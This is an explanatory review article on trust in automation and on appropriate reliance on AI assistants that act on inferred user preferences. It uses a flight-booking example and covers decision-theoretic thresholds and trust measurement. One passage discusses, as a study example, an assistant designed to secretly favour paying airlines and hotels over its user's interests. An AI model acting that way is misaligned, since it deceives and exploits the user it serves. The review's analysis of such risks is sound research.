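# Trust in automated systems and reliance on AI assistants that act on inferred preferences

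## What trust, reliance and inferred preferences are

Trust in automation is a field of psychology and engineering that studies how people decide how much to rely on machines. It developed around autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, whose mistakes are usually easy to notice. The field now also covers AI assistants, which are programs that run on a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language). These assistants increasingly carry out errands such as shopping and booking, and many draw conclusions about what their users want from emails, photos and past chats. An inferred preference is a conclusion of this kind about something the user never stated they wanted.

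A user tells her assistant that she has to be in Lisbon on Thursday. The assistant has read her past bookings, in which she nearly always took the cheapest fare, so it buys the cheapest ticket without asking. The ticket includes a seven-hour layover in Frankfurt. She has never ruled out long layovers, because the matter never came up. The dates are right and no error message appears. Whether the purchase was a mistake depends on what seven hours are worth to her, which the assistant had to guess.

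### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the standard definition of trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Both conditions hold for the traveller, because she cannot be sure what the assistant will pick and it spends her money.

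Reliance is behaviour. A traveller relies on an assistant if she lets its booking stand and takes the flight, whatever she thinks of the assistant. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust because other factors come between them. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it, and reliance affects trust in turn by giving the user experience of the system.

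How much people rely on AI can differ sharply from how much they trust it. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, said they had little trust in AI because it made up facts and was weak at mathematics. They still relied on it heavily because it was always available and they could ask it things anonymously. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. Similarly, the traveller might keep her ticket only because cancelling it would be worse for her than the layover.

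Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how capable it really is. Lee and See use "calibration" for the fit between trust and capability. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add that trust can be more or less specific, which matters for assistants. The traveller may have excellent grounds to trust her assistant with dates and prices but almost none to trust its guesses about her comfort. If she holds one level of trust for the whole product, a run of correct dates will raise her confidence in those guesses, even though it is no evidence that they are right.

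### When reliance is appropriate

Reliance is appropriate when people accept a system's output where it is right and reject it where it is wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, set out the four combinations in a grid, which looks like this for the Lisbon ticket:

| | User lets the booking stand | User cancels or changes it |
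| --- | --- | --- |
| The booking suits her | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The booking does not suit her | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost many of their benefits.

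Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off on 1% of healthy flights. Pilots will hear about ten false alarms for each true one, and some will start ignoring the alarm. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a task without regard to what is left for the human. Designing an assistant to buy first and leave its user to find the mistakes may be an example.

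Researchers disagree about how to judge a single case of reliance. Passi and colleagues borrow an example in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, but the AI is wrong this time. This is over-reliance if judged by the outcome, but following the AI was sensible given its expected accuracy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, set a stricter standard. They hold that the person must be able to tell good advice from bad, and that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system is merely complying. They also conclude that one cannot tell from trust scores whether reliance is appropriate.

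Expected accuracy seems the better standard for delegation, since people delegate to avoid examining every case. But nobody knows how accurate this assistant's guesses about this woman's layovers are. The outcome standard is also hard to apply here. Passi and colleagues point out that most studies assume that somebody knows the right answer beforehand and that an output is wholly right or wholly wrong. A cheap ticket with a tiresome stop is neither, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal advice may have no single correct answer.

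### How an assistant infers a preference

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, separates explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context. For example, a user might state "no overnight flights", while the system infers a preference for cheap fares from the user's past bookings.

Past choices are the most obvious evidence of a user's preferences. Since January 2026, Google's assistant Gemini has been able to use a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history if the user switches the feature on. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes how it planned his family's spring break from their past trips and suggested an overnight train journey. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* describes planning a family getaway from hotel confirmations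 and earlier travel. The Lisbon case differs mainly in that it also involves a purchase.

Assistants can also infer preferences from conversations and keep them in stored memory. When ChatGPT's memory launched in 2024, it saved notes mostly in response to a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes the replacement, a background process that goes through many chats and writes its own summary of the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT bases the itinerary on a taste for wildlife photography, quiet dinners and hotels with strong air conditioning, all stored from earlier travel planning. A common way to use stored memory is to retrieve notes that seem relevant and place them in the text the model reads along with the request.

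An assistant can go wrong when it infers what a person wants from what the person did. The traveller may have bought cheap fares because an employer set the budget, or because no direct flight existed. In Woodward's example, hundreds of photos taken at a golf course could lead Gemini to conclude that a user loves golf, when the user actually loves a son who plays. Developers know about the problem. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that watches its user work and whose model is instructed not to treat a recurring application or task as a preference. A model can also apply a correct inference where it isn't relevant, which Google calls "tunnel vision", according to MediaPost.

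An assistant's guess about a user may be based on what people in general tend to do rather than on the user's own history. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision* that such a guess can have the same predicted likelihood as one based on a long personal history. An 80% likelihood that a traveler will accept a layover might be based on ten of her trips or on none.

### Suggesting, asking and acting

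An assistant can do three things with an inference. It can suggest, by putting the cheap Frankfurt connection at the top of a list and leaving the purchase to the user. It can ask the user to confirm the inference ("do you mind a long stop?") or the purchase before going ahead. Or it can act, by buying the ticket without asking. An and colleagues add waiting and staying silent, which matter for assistants that start conversations.

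Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Roughly, the user is an operator when the assistant suggests, a consultant or approver when it asks, and an observer when it acts. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose the level and that it need not rise with capability, so a very able assistant can still have to ask. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports that people often prefer to confirm before an assistant acts, but vary in how much initiative they will allow. It gives "Always ask before purchases over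 $50" as a sample rule.

An and colleagues propose that an assistant should decide whether to act or only suggest based on how much evidence it has of the user's preference. Their home assistant adjusts the lights by itself when it has seen the user's preference many times in the same setting, but only suggests the change in a new setting. They also favour actions that the user can reverse, unlike buying a non-refundable ticket. They have not tested the proposal in a trial.

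Reliance takes a different form at each level. When the assistant offers a list, the user relies on it by choosing from the list and by never seeing what it left out. When the assistant asks first, she relies on it by approving. Once it has acted, she relies on it by doing nothing, and an observer can't tell whether she is content with the ticket or hasn't opened the email.

### How a preference differs from an altitude

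Other people and instruments can check whether an autopilot is holding its altitude or a smoke alarm is responding to smoke, and a bad enough error becomes obvious, as it did on the *Royal Majesty*. The assistant's target is a state of the user, which no outside instrument can measure, so it has to be checked through what she says or does.

This makes checking easier in one respect, but only if the user has a simple, settled preference and the assistant shows her its guess. She can then reject a guess that she likes aisle seats in a second, without any instrument. Woodward describes this sort of correction ("Remember, I prefer window seats").

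Often a user has no preference for the assistant to infer until their conversation brings one about. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and took them through ten features, such as neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. All of them needed help on at least one feature. They went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after examples and in 75% after explanations. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how AI agents work with users, includes a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes until the agent mentions them, and then wants them.

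People can also be wrong about preferences they do have. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people choose, 15 times each, which of two emails they would rather have AI help to draft. Participants then ranked what had driven their choices, and on average they put urgency first. But urgency did not correlate with their choices, while the effort of writing the email clearly did (0.597). Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. Urgency ranked only narrowly above effort (2.06 against 2.18, where 1 is top), and the correlations rest on 16 invented emails. A rule based on people's behaviour predicted 61.3% of choices and one based on their stated reasons predicted 57.7%, so neither was very accurate. The results are still a reason not to assume that users accurately report what they want.

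Preferences also change, so a single later choice is an unreliable standard for judging an inference wrong. *DRACULA* (2026) compared the steps that users wanted an AI research agent to take with the steps the same users picked when they chose again. Their second choices predicted their first with a score of 0.672, where 1 is perfect, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.664 using their history. One user wanted a report to open with definitions when it was for an audience, but left them out when reading it alone. The users' score is not quite an upper limit for models, since GPT-5 did poorly on users whose choices were stable.

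The traveller may never discover the error, because she does not see the direct flight that cost €40 more. If the layover annoys her, she may well blame the airline or the route. Google says that Gemini will try to show which personal information it used. OpenAI warns on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that the sources listed under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it, and that the memory summary can leave things out. So even a user who checks may not find the inference that led to her layover in Frankfurt.

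### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can identify what comes between trust and reliance, but not how much each factor matters for a given assistant. Questionnaires measure trust, but Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that they capture it at a single moment, although it changes over time. Experiments with alarms and similar automation can fill in all four cells of the grid because the experimenter knows when the machine is wrong. It is unclear whether their results carry over to guesses about what a person wants. Experiments come closer to this case when researchers have a machine make baseless claims about people's own feelings or tastes and see who accepts them. Experiments on delegation show when people hand over a choice and what would make them take it back.

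Tests of assistants measure trustworthiness, meaning how often the inference matches what people say or later choose. They do not measure whether users can tell good guesses from bad ones. Usage records show what people approve and interrupt in real work, but cannot distinguish contentment from inattention. Surveys, interviews and studies in people's homes can collect people's reasons, but are subject to the limits on self-knowledge that Lai and colleagues encountered. Trials of remedies, such as a confirmation step or a visible reason for each guess, can show whether a design change makes reliance follow accuracy more closely. A direct test of how well trust predicts appropriate reliance on an assistant like the traveller's would have to record her trust, what she let stand, and what she wanted before the assistant chose for her.

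## Theories of how trust turns into reliance

### Lee and See's loop

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People base their trust in a machine on information about it, their trust influences whether they use it, and using it gives them new information.

The information covers the machine's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, such as how often it gets the right result. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the task. Purpose is why its designers built it. For the traveller with the ticket to Lisbon, performance is the assistant's record on earlier bookings, process is how it infers her preferences from past fares, and purpose is the maker's aim, which might be to please her, to sell tickets, or both.

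People also infer one basis for trust from another. After ten good bookings, the traveller may conclude that the assistant's method is sound. Or she may expect good bookings because the maker advertises the assistant as designed to fit her preferences. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators trusted a controller after reading a description of its purpose, before it had any track record. They add that trust is steadier when it has more than one basis.

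Trust then changes gradually. A fault lowers trust most when it first occurs, but the effect lingers and trust recovers slowly. A small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large, constant one, because people learn to work around a constant fault. For example, once the traveller knows that her assistant always ignores layovers, she can check the layovers herself and leave the rest to the assistant.

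Trust and reliance can also reinforce each other. Someone who distrusts a machine won't use it, and so never sees it work. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to rely on a machine entirely and another never to use it. People also monitor a machine less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even when the machine makes occasional mistakes. Consistent with this, Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. How trust develops depends on how well people interpret the information they get. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) states that people can base trust on adequate expectations only if they assess the system accurately.

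### Trust compared with self-confidence

A person who distrusts a machine may still use it if the alternative is to do the job badly by hand. Lee and Moray therefore proposed that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and otherwise control the system by hand. In Lee's experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, a model combining trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the automatic controllers.

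In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) model an operator's preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. The operator switches between manual and automatic control only when the difference passes a threshold, which they set at 0.27 to fit their data. If trust is 0.6 and self-confidence is 0.8, the difference is −0.2, which is too small to trigger a switch, so an operator who started on automatic control stays there. If reliance on assistants works the same way, the default setting matters a good deal. A user whose assistant buys tickets unless told otherwise may leave that setting on even though she trusts the assistant less than she trusts herself.

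The meaning of self-confidence is less clear when the machine is guessing the user's own wishes. The traveller probably thinks she knows better than any assistant what a seven-hour layover is worth to her, but she may also think the assistant searches fares better than she does. The rule allows only one comparison, but a booking involves both skills, and if she hands over the search, she also hands over the judgement about layovers.

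People can also misjudge their own ability. Lee and See mention an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. The email writers whom Lai and colleagues studied were poor at naming what drove their own choices. Suppose a user knows that, 70% of the time, an assistant picks the option she will be happiest with. If she would manage 60% herself but believes she would manage 90%, she will reject the assistant and do worse, so she under-relies on it even though her trust in it is perfectly calibrated.

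### Where trust comes from before there is a record

In a 2015 review of 127 studies, Hoff and Bashir sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the task, the risks, and the person's workload and mood. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Some of it forms before use, for instance from the system's reputation, and some changes as people use the system.

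Only that last part depends directly on how accurate this particular assistant is. Lee and See note that a person's predisposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship goes on. When the assistant's guesses are hidden, predisposition may keep mattering, because the user learns so little from each booking. Two people could then use the same assistant for a year and still differ in trust mainly because one is more trusting or likes the brand.

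### When an assistant should act on a guess

The theories so far concern the user's decision, but an assistant also needs a rule for when to act on what it has inferred. Horvitz proposed one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). University courses still teach it, and Mutlu describes it in his lecture slides as the foundational framework for proactive systems. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing.

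There are four possible outcomes, because the user either has the goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each a value, or utility. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, then:

- expected value of acting = p × (value of acting when the user has the goal) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when the user doesn't)
- expected value of not acting = p × (value of inaction when the user has the goal) + (1 − p) × (value of inaction when the user doesn't)

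The program should act when the first is larger. Horvitz finds the threshold, p*, by setting the two equal. Call the gain the amount by which acting beats inaction when the user has the goal, and the cost the amount by which it falls short when the user doesn't. Solving for p then gives

p* = cost ÷ (cost + gain)

Suppose that, compared with leaving the purchase to her, the traveller gains 10 if the assistant buys the right ticket without asking and loses 90 if it buys the wrong one. Then p* = 90 ÷ (90 + 10) = 0.9. At a probability of 0.8, the assistant should leave the purchase to her, because the expected value of buying is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. If she could return the ticket and lost only 10 from a mistake, the threshold would fall to 0.5. Horvitz points out that the threshold also changes with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on other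 work, while a user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to act.

If the assistant can also ask a question, there are two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. Suppose a question causes the traveller 1 unit of bother whatever she answers, and she always answers correctly. The assistant should then ask at any probability between 0.1 and about 0.99. Being able to ask a question that is only a small bother therefore raises the probability needed to buy without asking from 0.9 to nearly 0.99. Assuming that she always answers correctly is optimistic, though, since the sweater shoppers in the study by Saracay and colleagues all needed some help before they could answer.

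The rule is sound as decision theory, but its inputs are harder to get for a travel assistant than they were for LookOut. The probability has to be accurate. An assistant that gives its guess a 0.95 probability of being right will buy the ticket, expecting an average gain of 5, but if such guesses are right only 80% of the time, the purchase loses 10 on average. LookOut could correct its estimates because it recorded whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. When an assistant buys a ticket, nobody finds out what the traveller would have bought.

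The assistant also has to estimate how much harm a mistake would do. LookOut used default values that users could change, and its mistakes only put a calendar on the screen. The figure of 90 for a wrong ticket depends on how much the traveller dislikes long stops, which is the same preference the assistant is uncertain about. If it wrongly infers that she doesn't mind them, it will also underestimate the harm of a wrong ticket, which makes it more likely to act.

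### When checking pays

The traveller has a similar calculation to make when she decides whether to look over a booking. Lee and See mention Moray's suggestion that a sensible operator balances the cost of monitoring against the probability of failure. In a simple version, checking pays when

cost of checking < (1 − believed accuracy) × loss from an error × chance that checking finds it

In this example with invented numbers, a wrong booking causes a loss of 20, a check has a 0.5 chance of catching the error, and checking costs 0.5. A traveller who believes the assistant is right 97% of the time expects a check to save her 0.03 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is less than the cost of checking, so she doesn't check. If the true accuracy is 74%, a check would save 0.26 × 20 × 0.5 = 2.6 on average, and skipping it leaves her 2.1 worse off per booking. With these numbers, anyone who believes the accuracy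 is above 95% will skip the check. Her decision follows sensibly from a mistaken belief, not from laziness, and calibrating her trust would correct it.

Calibration doesn't help her, however, if checks rarely find the error. Suppose the confirmation email gives the price and dates but makes the layover hard to spot and never mentions the direct flight. If the detection chance falls to 0.05, a check saves only 0.26 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.26. Checking then isn't worth the effort, even for a traveller who knows that the assistant is wrong a quarter of the time. She can either stop delegating or accept the errors. A line in the email such as "I assumed you don't mind a long stop" could make checking worthwhile, because the error would be easier to find and the check would take less effort.

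The formula can overstate the value of checking because it treats an error as fully reversible once found. For example, checking after the purchase of a non-refundable ticket recovers little or nothing.

### What happens when the guess is hidden

In Lee and See's loop, trust shapes reliance, and reliance gives the user information about performance that should in turn shape trust. When the user cannot see whether the assistant guessed her preferences correctly, the second link is damaged more than the first. A traveller can still act on her trust by letting the assistant book a flight, but afterwards she sees only the flight she got, not the one she would have preferred. She can learn about the assistant's process only if it shows its reasons, and even those may be incomplete. The maker's description of the product's purpose is still available to her. Her trust may come to rest mostly on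 that description and on whatever attitudes and expectations she already had.

Lee and See described a milder version of this problem. A person can watch a radar display without acting on it, but can see how an automatic pump controller performs only by letting it run. They suggest this is one reason trust does not fully recover after a controller improves. Gao and Lee include this difference in their model, and their simulated operators return to repaired automation more slowly when they can observe it only by using it. In both cases, people who use the machine can see how well it works. But when an assistant acts on a hidden guess about what the user wants, relying on it may reveal very little about how well it performs.

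In the equation for belief, an operator's belief about the machine's capability moves part of the way towards its true capability at each step when information is available. With the fairly clear interface in one condition, it moves half the way. If it moved only a hundredth of the way, the operator would barely sense a gradual change in capability. Without information, belief drifts back to where it started.

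Suppose the traveller at first believes the assistant is 97% accurate, when it is actually 74% accurate. If each booking closes half the remaining gap between her belief and the true figure, her belief falls to about 86% after one booking, and by the calculation above she should start checking. If each booking closes a hundredth of the remaining gap, her belief takes ten bookings to fall below 95%. If she learns nothing from her bookings, it stays at 97%.

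That is arguably the optimistic case, since the model treats silence as no information. A user may instead count every booking she has no complaint about as a success. If the true accuracy were 74%, she would have to overlook about eight in nine errors to believe it was 97%. Lee and See's remark that trust can grow when faults go unnoticed fits this case better than Gao and Lee's account, in which trust drifts back to its starting point. This difference can be tested, because trust should keep rising with use without any improvement in accuracy under Lee and See's account but not under Gao and Lee's.

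In either case, trust could be a good predictor of how much users rely on the assistant but a poor predictor of whether that reliance is appropriate. The users who trusted the assistant most would check it least, even though nothing would ensure that it was most accurate for them.

### Trust in competence and trust in alignment

An assistant may make a bad booking because it guessed the user's preferences wrongly or because it has a conflict of interest. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) distinguish trust in competence, the expectation that an assistant can do what it is supposed to, from trust in alignment, the expectation that it serves the user's values and interests. They apply both kinds of trust to developers as well as assistants, since a developer might be able to build an assistant that serves the user but prefer not to. In their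 example, a user thinks of the assistant as a friend who books holidays to the user's taste, but it is designed to favour flights and hotels from companies that have paid for access.

Alignment in this sense covers what other writers call integrity and benevolence, which Lee and See place under process and purpose. Lee and See also wrote that automation embodies its designers' intentions. So the distinction partly regroups older ideas, but treating the developer as a separate object of trust is useful when the developer may earn money from the booking.

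The Lisbon ticket is hard to classify as a failure of either competence or alignment. Misreading her past fares looks like a lack of competence, but it means the assistant fails to pursue what she values, which Manzini and colleagues would call misalignment. When an assistant acts on inferred preferences, being aligned depends largely on guessing well. The two failures are easier to tell apart by their evidence and remedies. Telling the assistant "no long stops" may fix a bad guess, but it won't remove a preference for a paying airline.

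The traveller would also struggle to tell the two apart. Suppose an impartial assistant would choose a certain airline on 30% of her trips and a paid one on 40%. Over six trips, she would expect to fly with that airline about twice in either case. An auditor with records of 10,000 similar bookings would easily see the difference. This supports Manzini and colleagues' proposal that evidence for trust should come from the developer's practices and outside oversight as well as the assistant's design.

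Their argument is philosophical, as they acknowledge, and doesn't show that users keep the two kinds of trust apart. Some of the research they cite suggests that users don't. People tend to see more autonomous systems as more competent, and human-like features can make an assistant seem friendly and therefore on the user's side. Neither autonomy nor friendliness is good evidence that an assistant infers users' preferences well.

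### Whether calibration is the right goal

The theories above assume that trust should match accuracy. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply this goal too widely. They accept it for "small-world" problems, in which the options, outcomes and aims are all known, but object to it for "large-world" problems, in which people only partly know their aims or circumstances. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is injured. Matching trust to the tool's accuracy does not address whether the hiker should have been choosing by distance at all.

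Benk and Sokol find three assumptions behind calibration: someone can say which outputs are correct, the standard of correctness does not change, and the framing of the decision is fixed. The Lisbon booking meets the first assumption for dates and prices but not for the layover. The second is the most worrying for an assistant that acts on inferred preferences, because the assistant may change those preferences. After a year of cheap tickets with long stops, the traveller might come to see such stops as normal. The assistant's guesses would then match her preferences better, even though it had learned nothing about her. The third assumption fails when, for instance, she would rather have taken the meeting by video than flown.

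The argument is strongest for people like the sweater shoppers, who worked out what they wanted along the way, and weaker for settled tastes such as an aisle seat. Calibration is also possible without a known answer in every case. The traveller only needs a fair idea of how often she would have objected had she seen the alternatives first, and an assistant could give her one by showing her the alternatives on a sample of trips. This standard doesn't work when seeing the alternatives creates the preference, so it suits routine purchases better than unfamiliar ones. Benk and Sokol themselves say that trust still matters and that they are criticising calibration as a general-purpose approach.

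They would rather have people and AI systems work out together what is uncertain, including the person's goals. Similarly, Chiou and Lee argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that information about purpose, process and performance is not enough when a task is poorly defined. They propose judging a machine on "responsivity", which includes anticipating a person's needs and preferences and reporting its limits as they arise. They have yet to test their criteria on people. Users also find it hard to judge how well a system anticipates their preferences, so making this a criterion does not solve the original problem. Reporting limits would help more, because the user would know which bookings to check.

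Working out goals together takes time, and people delegate to save time. The effort may be worthwhile when choosing a house or a job, but few people would want to make it for every flight. Benk and Sokol list other strategies for simplifying decisions besides relying on an AI recommendation, such as adopting a rule in advance. If the traveller tells her assistant once that she won't accept a stop of more than two hours, it no longer has to infer that preference, and she can quickly check a booking against the rule.

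## How trust and appropriate reliance are measured

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people do. Judging whether the reliance was appropriate is harder, particularly when the system has to infer the user's preferences.

### Trust questionnaires

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a US Air Force report, introduced what became the field's standard questionnaire. A journal version followed in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements are unfavourable, such as that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it, and seven are favourable, such as that the system is dependable or has integrity. Some researchers reverse the five unfavourable ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average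 all 12. Others report separate averages for distrust and trust.

According to expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires, the scale's developers tested single words associated with trust and then turned them into statements without reporting how. It is unclear whether the developers ever tested the statements.

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) had people read short stories about AI systems and then fill in a trust scale. In one story, an assistant had recommended a phone plan that turned out to have poor reception. In another, it had listed paying companies first without saying so. Trust was clearly lower after the bad versions than after the good ones. For a flight-booking app, the average trust score was 4.83 when the app treated its user fairly and 3.18 when it didn't.

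Readers of these stories learned what had gone wrong, so the results show that the scale responds to failures people know about. The traveller with the Lisbon ticket knows of no failure, so her score would probably be the same whether the assistant had guessed her feelings about layovers well or badly.

McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item short form, on which respondents rate whether they are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. It is quick enough to repeat during a task. It leaves out integrity because the integrity items performed less well statistically. Scores on the short form still fell from 5.30 to 2.92 when the assistant favoured paying companies, so it can detect a loss of trust but not the reason for it. Both forms strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. But respondents stated those intentions about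 a story, just after rating their trust, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do with their own money.

Körber's 2019 trust questionnaire has 19 items divided into subscales. The items listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) cover whether the system interprets situations correctly, whether it reacts unpredictably and whether its developers are trustworthy. Scoring competence and the developers' intentions separately is useful when assessing an assistant that might misread its user or favour an airline that pays its developers.

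Many researchers write their own questions about trust rather than using an established scale. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed about thirty measures and found that these home-made questions were the most common, often a single item asking how much the respondent trusts the system. Such questions are convenient but make studies hard to compare.

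Assistants that act on inferred preferences pose a further problem because none of Jian and colleagues' 12 items concerns how well the system knows what the respondent wants. A traveller thinking of dates and prices could rate her assistant as highly dependable without having any view on how well it guesses her preferences. Researchers could rewrite the items to cover those guesses, but they would have to validate the new version, which they rarely do when they adapt the scale.

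### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because ratings of the two were almost perfectly opposed, with a correlation of about −0.95. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, found a weaker correlation of −0.70. They showed 1,485 people one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other badly, for example by stating that the sky is brown. A statistical model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted the answers much better than a one-factor model, although it still missed the usual standard on one of three measures of fit. Scharowski and colleagues advise against combining the items into one score. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they kept the overall score because the 12 items were highly internally consistent.

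A score that combines favourable and unfavourable items can be similar for people with very different views of a system. Someone who answers 6 to every item gets an overall score of 4.3, and someone who answers 2 to every item gets 3.7. The first person sees strong reasons both to trust the system and to distrust it, while the second sees few reasons for either. A traveller who trusts her assistant with dates but distrusts its judgement about comfort might answer like the first person.

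Both groups of researchers acknowledge that the second factor may partly be an effect of wording. All the distrust items are negative statements, which people sometimes misread or answer carelessly. To test this, researchers would need to word some distrust items positively and some trust items negatively. Until then, reporting two scores is safer because readers can combine them later.

The original version of the scale may also be skewed toward positive ratings, according to evidence that Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues report in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*. A small part of such a skew could come from the mix of items. Seven are favourable and only five are not, so a respondent who tends to agree with any statement, such as one who answers 6 throughout, ends up above the midpoint of 4. An upward bias does little harm when researchers compare two groups on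 the same scale, but it matters more when they want to know whether people trust a system too much.

### Measures of behaviour

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the system's advice. It includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the advice. The switching rate excludes these cases by measuring how often people who first disagreed with the system changed to its answer.

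For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Suppose the traveller first says she would pay €60 to avoid a seven-hour layover. Her assistant suggests €20, based on her past fares, and she settles on €50. She has moved €10 of a possible €40, so the weight is 0.25. The measure doesn't work if the advice equals her first answer, because the formula divides by zero. It requires no correct answer, so it can be used for tastes, but it can't show whether she was right to change her answer.

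For machines that act on their own, researchers record how often people delegate a task, take over from the machine or check the result. They also track people's gaze, assuming that people watch a machine less when they trust it. But someone may look away because another task is urgent, or look longer because the display is confusing. Gaze tracking is also of little use when an assistant buys a ticket while its user is asleep. The nearest equivalent would be to record whether the user opens the confirmation email and how long they spend on it.

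Some researchers treat reliance behaviour, such as letting an assistant's booking stand, as a measure of trust itself. Kohn and colleagues class most such behaviour as risk-taking, which trust encourages but which also happens for other reasons. Scharowski and colleagues say that a study that measures only reliance has not measured trust. A researcher who defines trust as letting bookings stand can't test whether trust predicts reliance, because the two will match perfectly whatever the travellers feel. Separate measures of self-report and behaviour show a looser link. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-rated reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations.

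### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Agreement and switching rates do not take account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that do. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The ratios use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

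- relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps a right answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a traveller looks at 100 pairs of flights and says which flight in each pair is cheaper once baggage fees are included. An assistant then gives its answer, and she can change hers. The invented results are:

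| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 30 = 40%, and her relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 10 = 80%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the first and last rows because the advice there only confirmed what she already thought. Leaving them out makes her look much less careless. She ended up with the assistant's wrong answer in 12 of the 20 cases where it was wrong, but in 10 of those she had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

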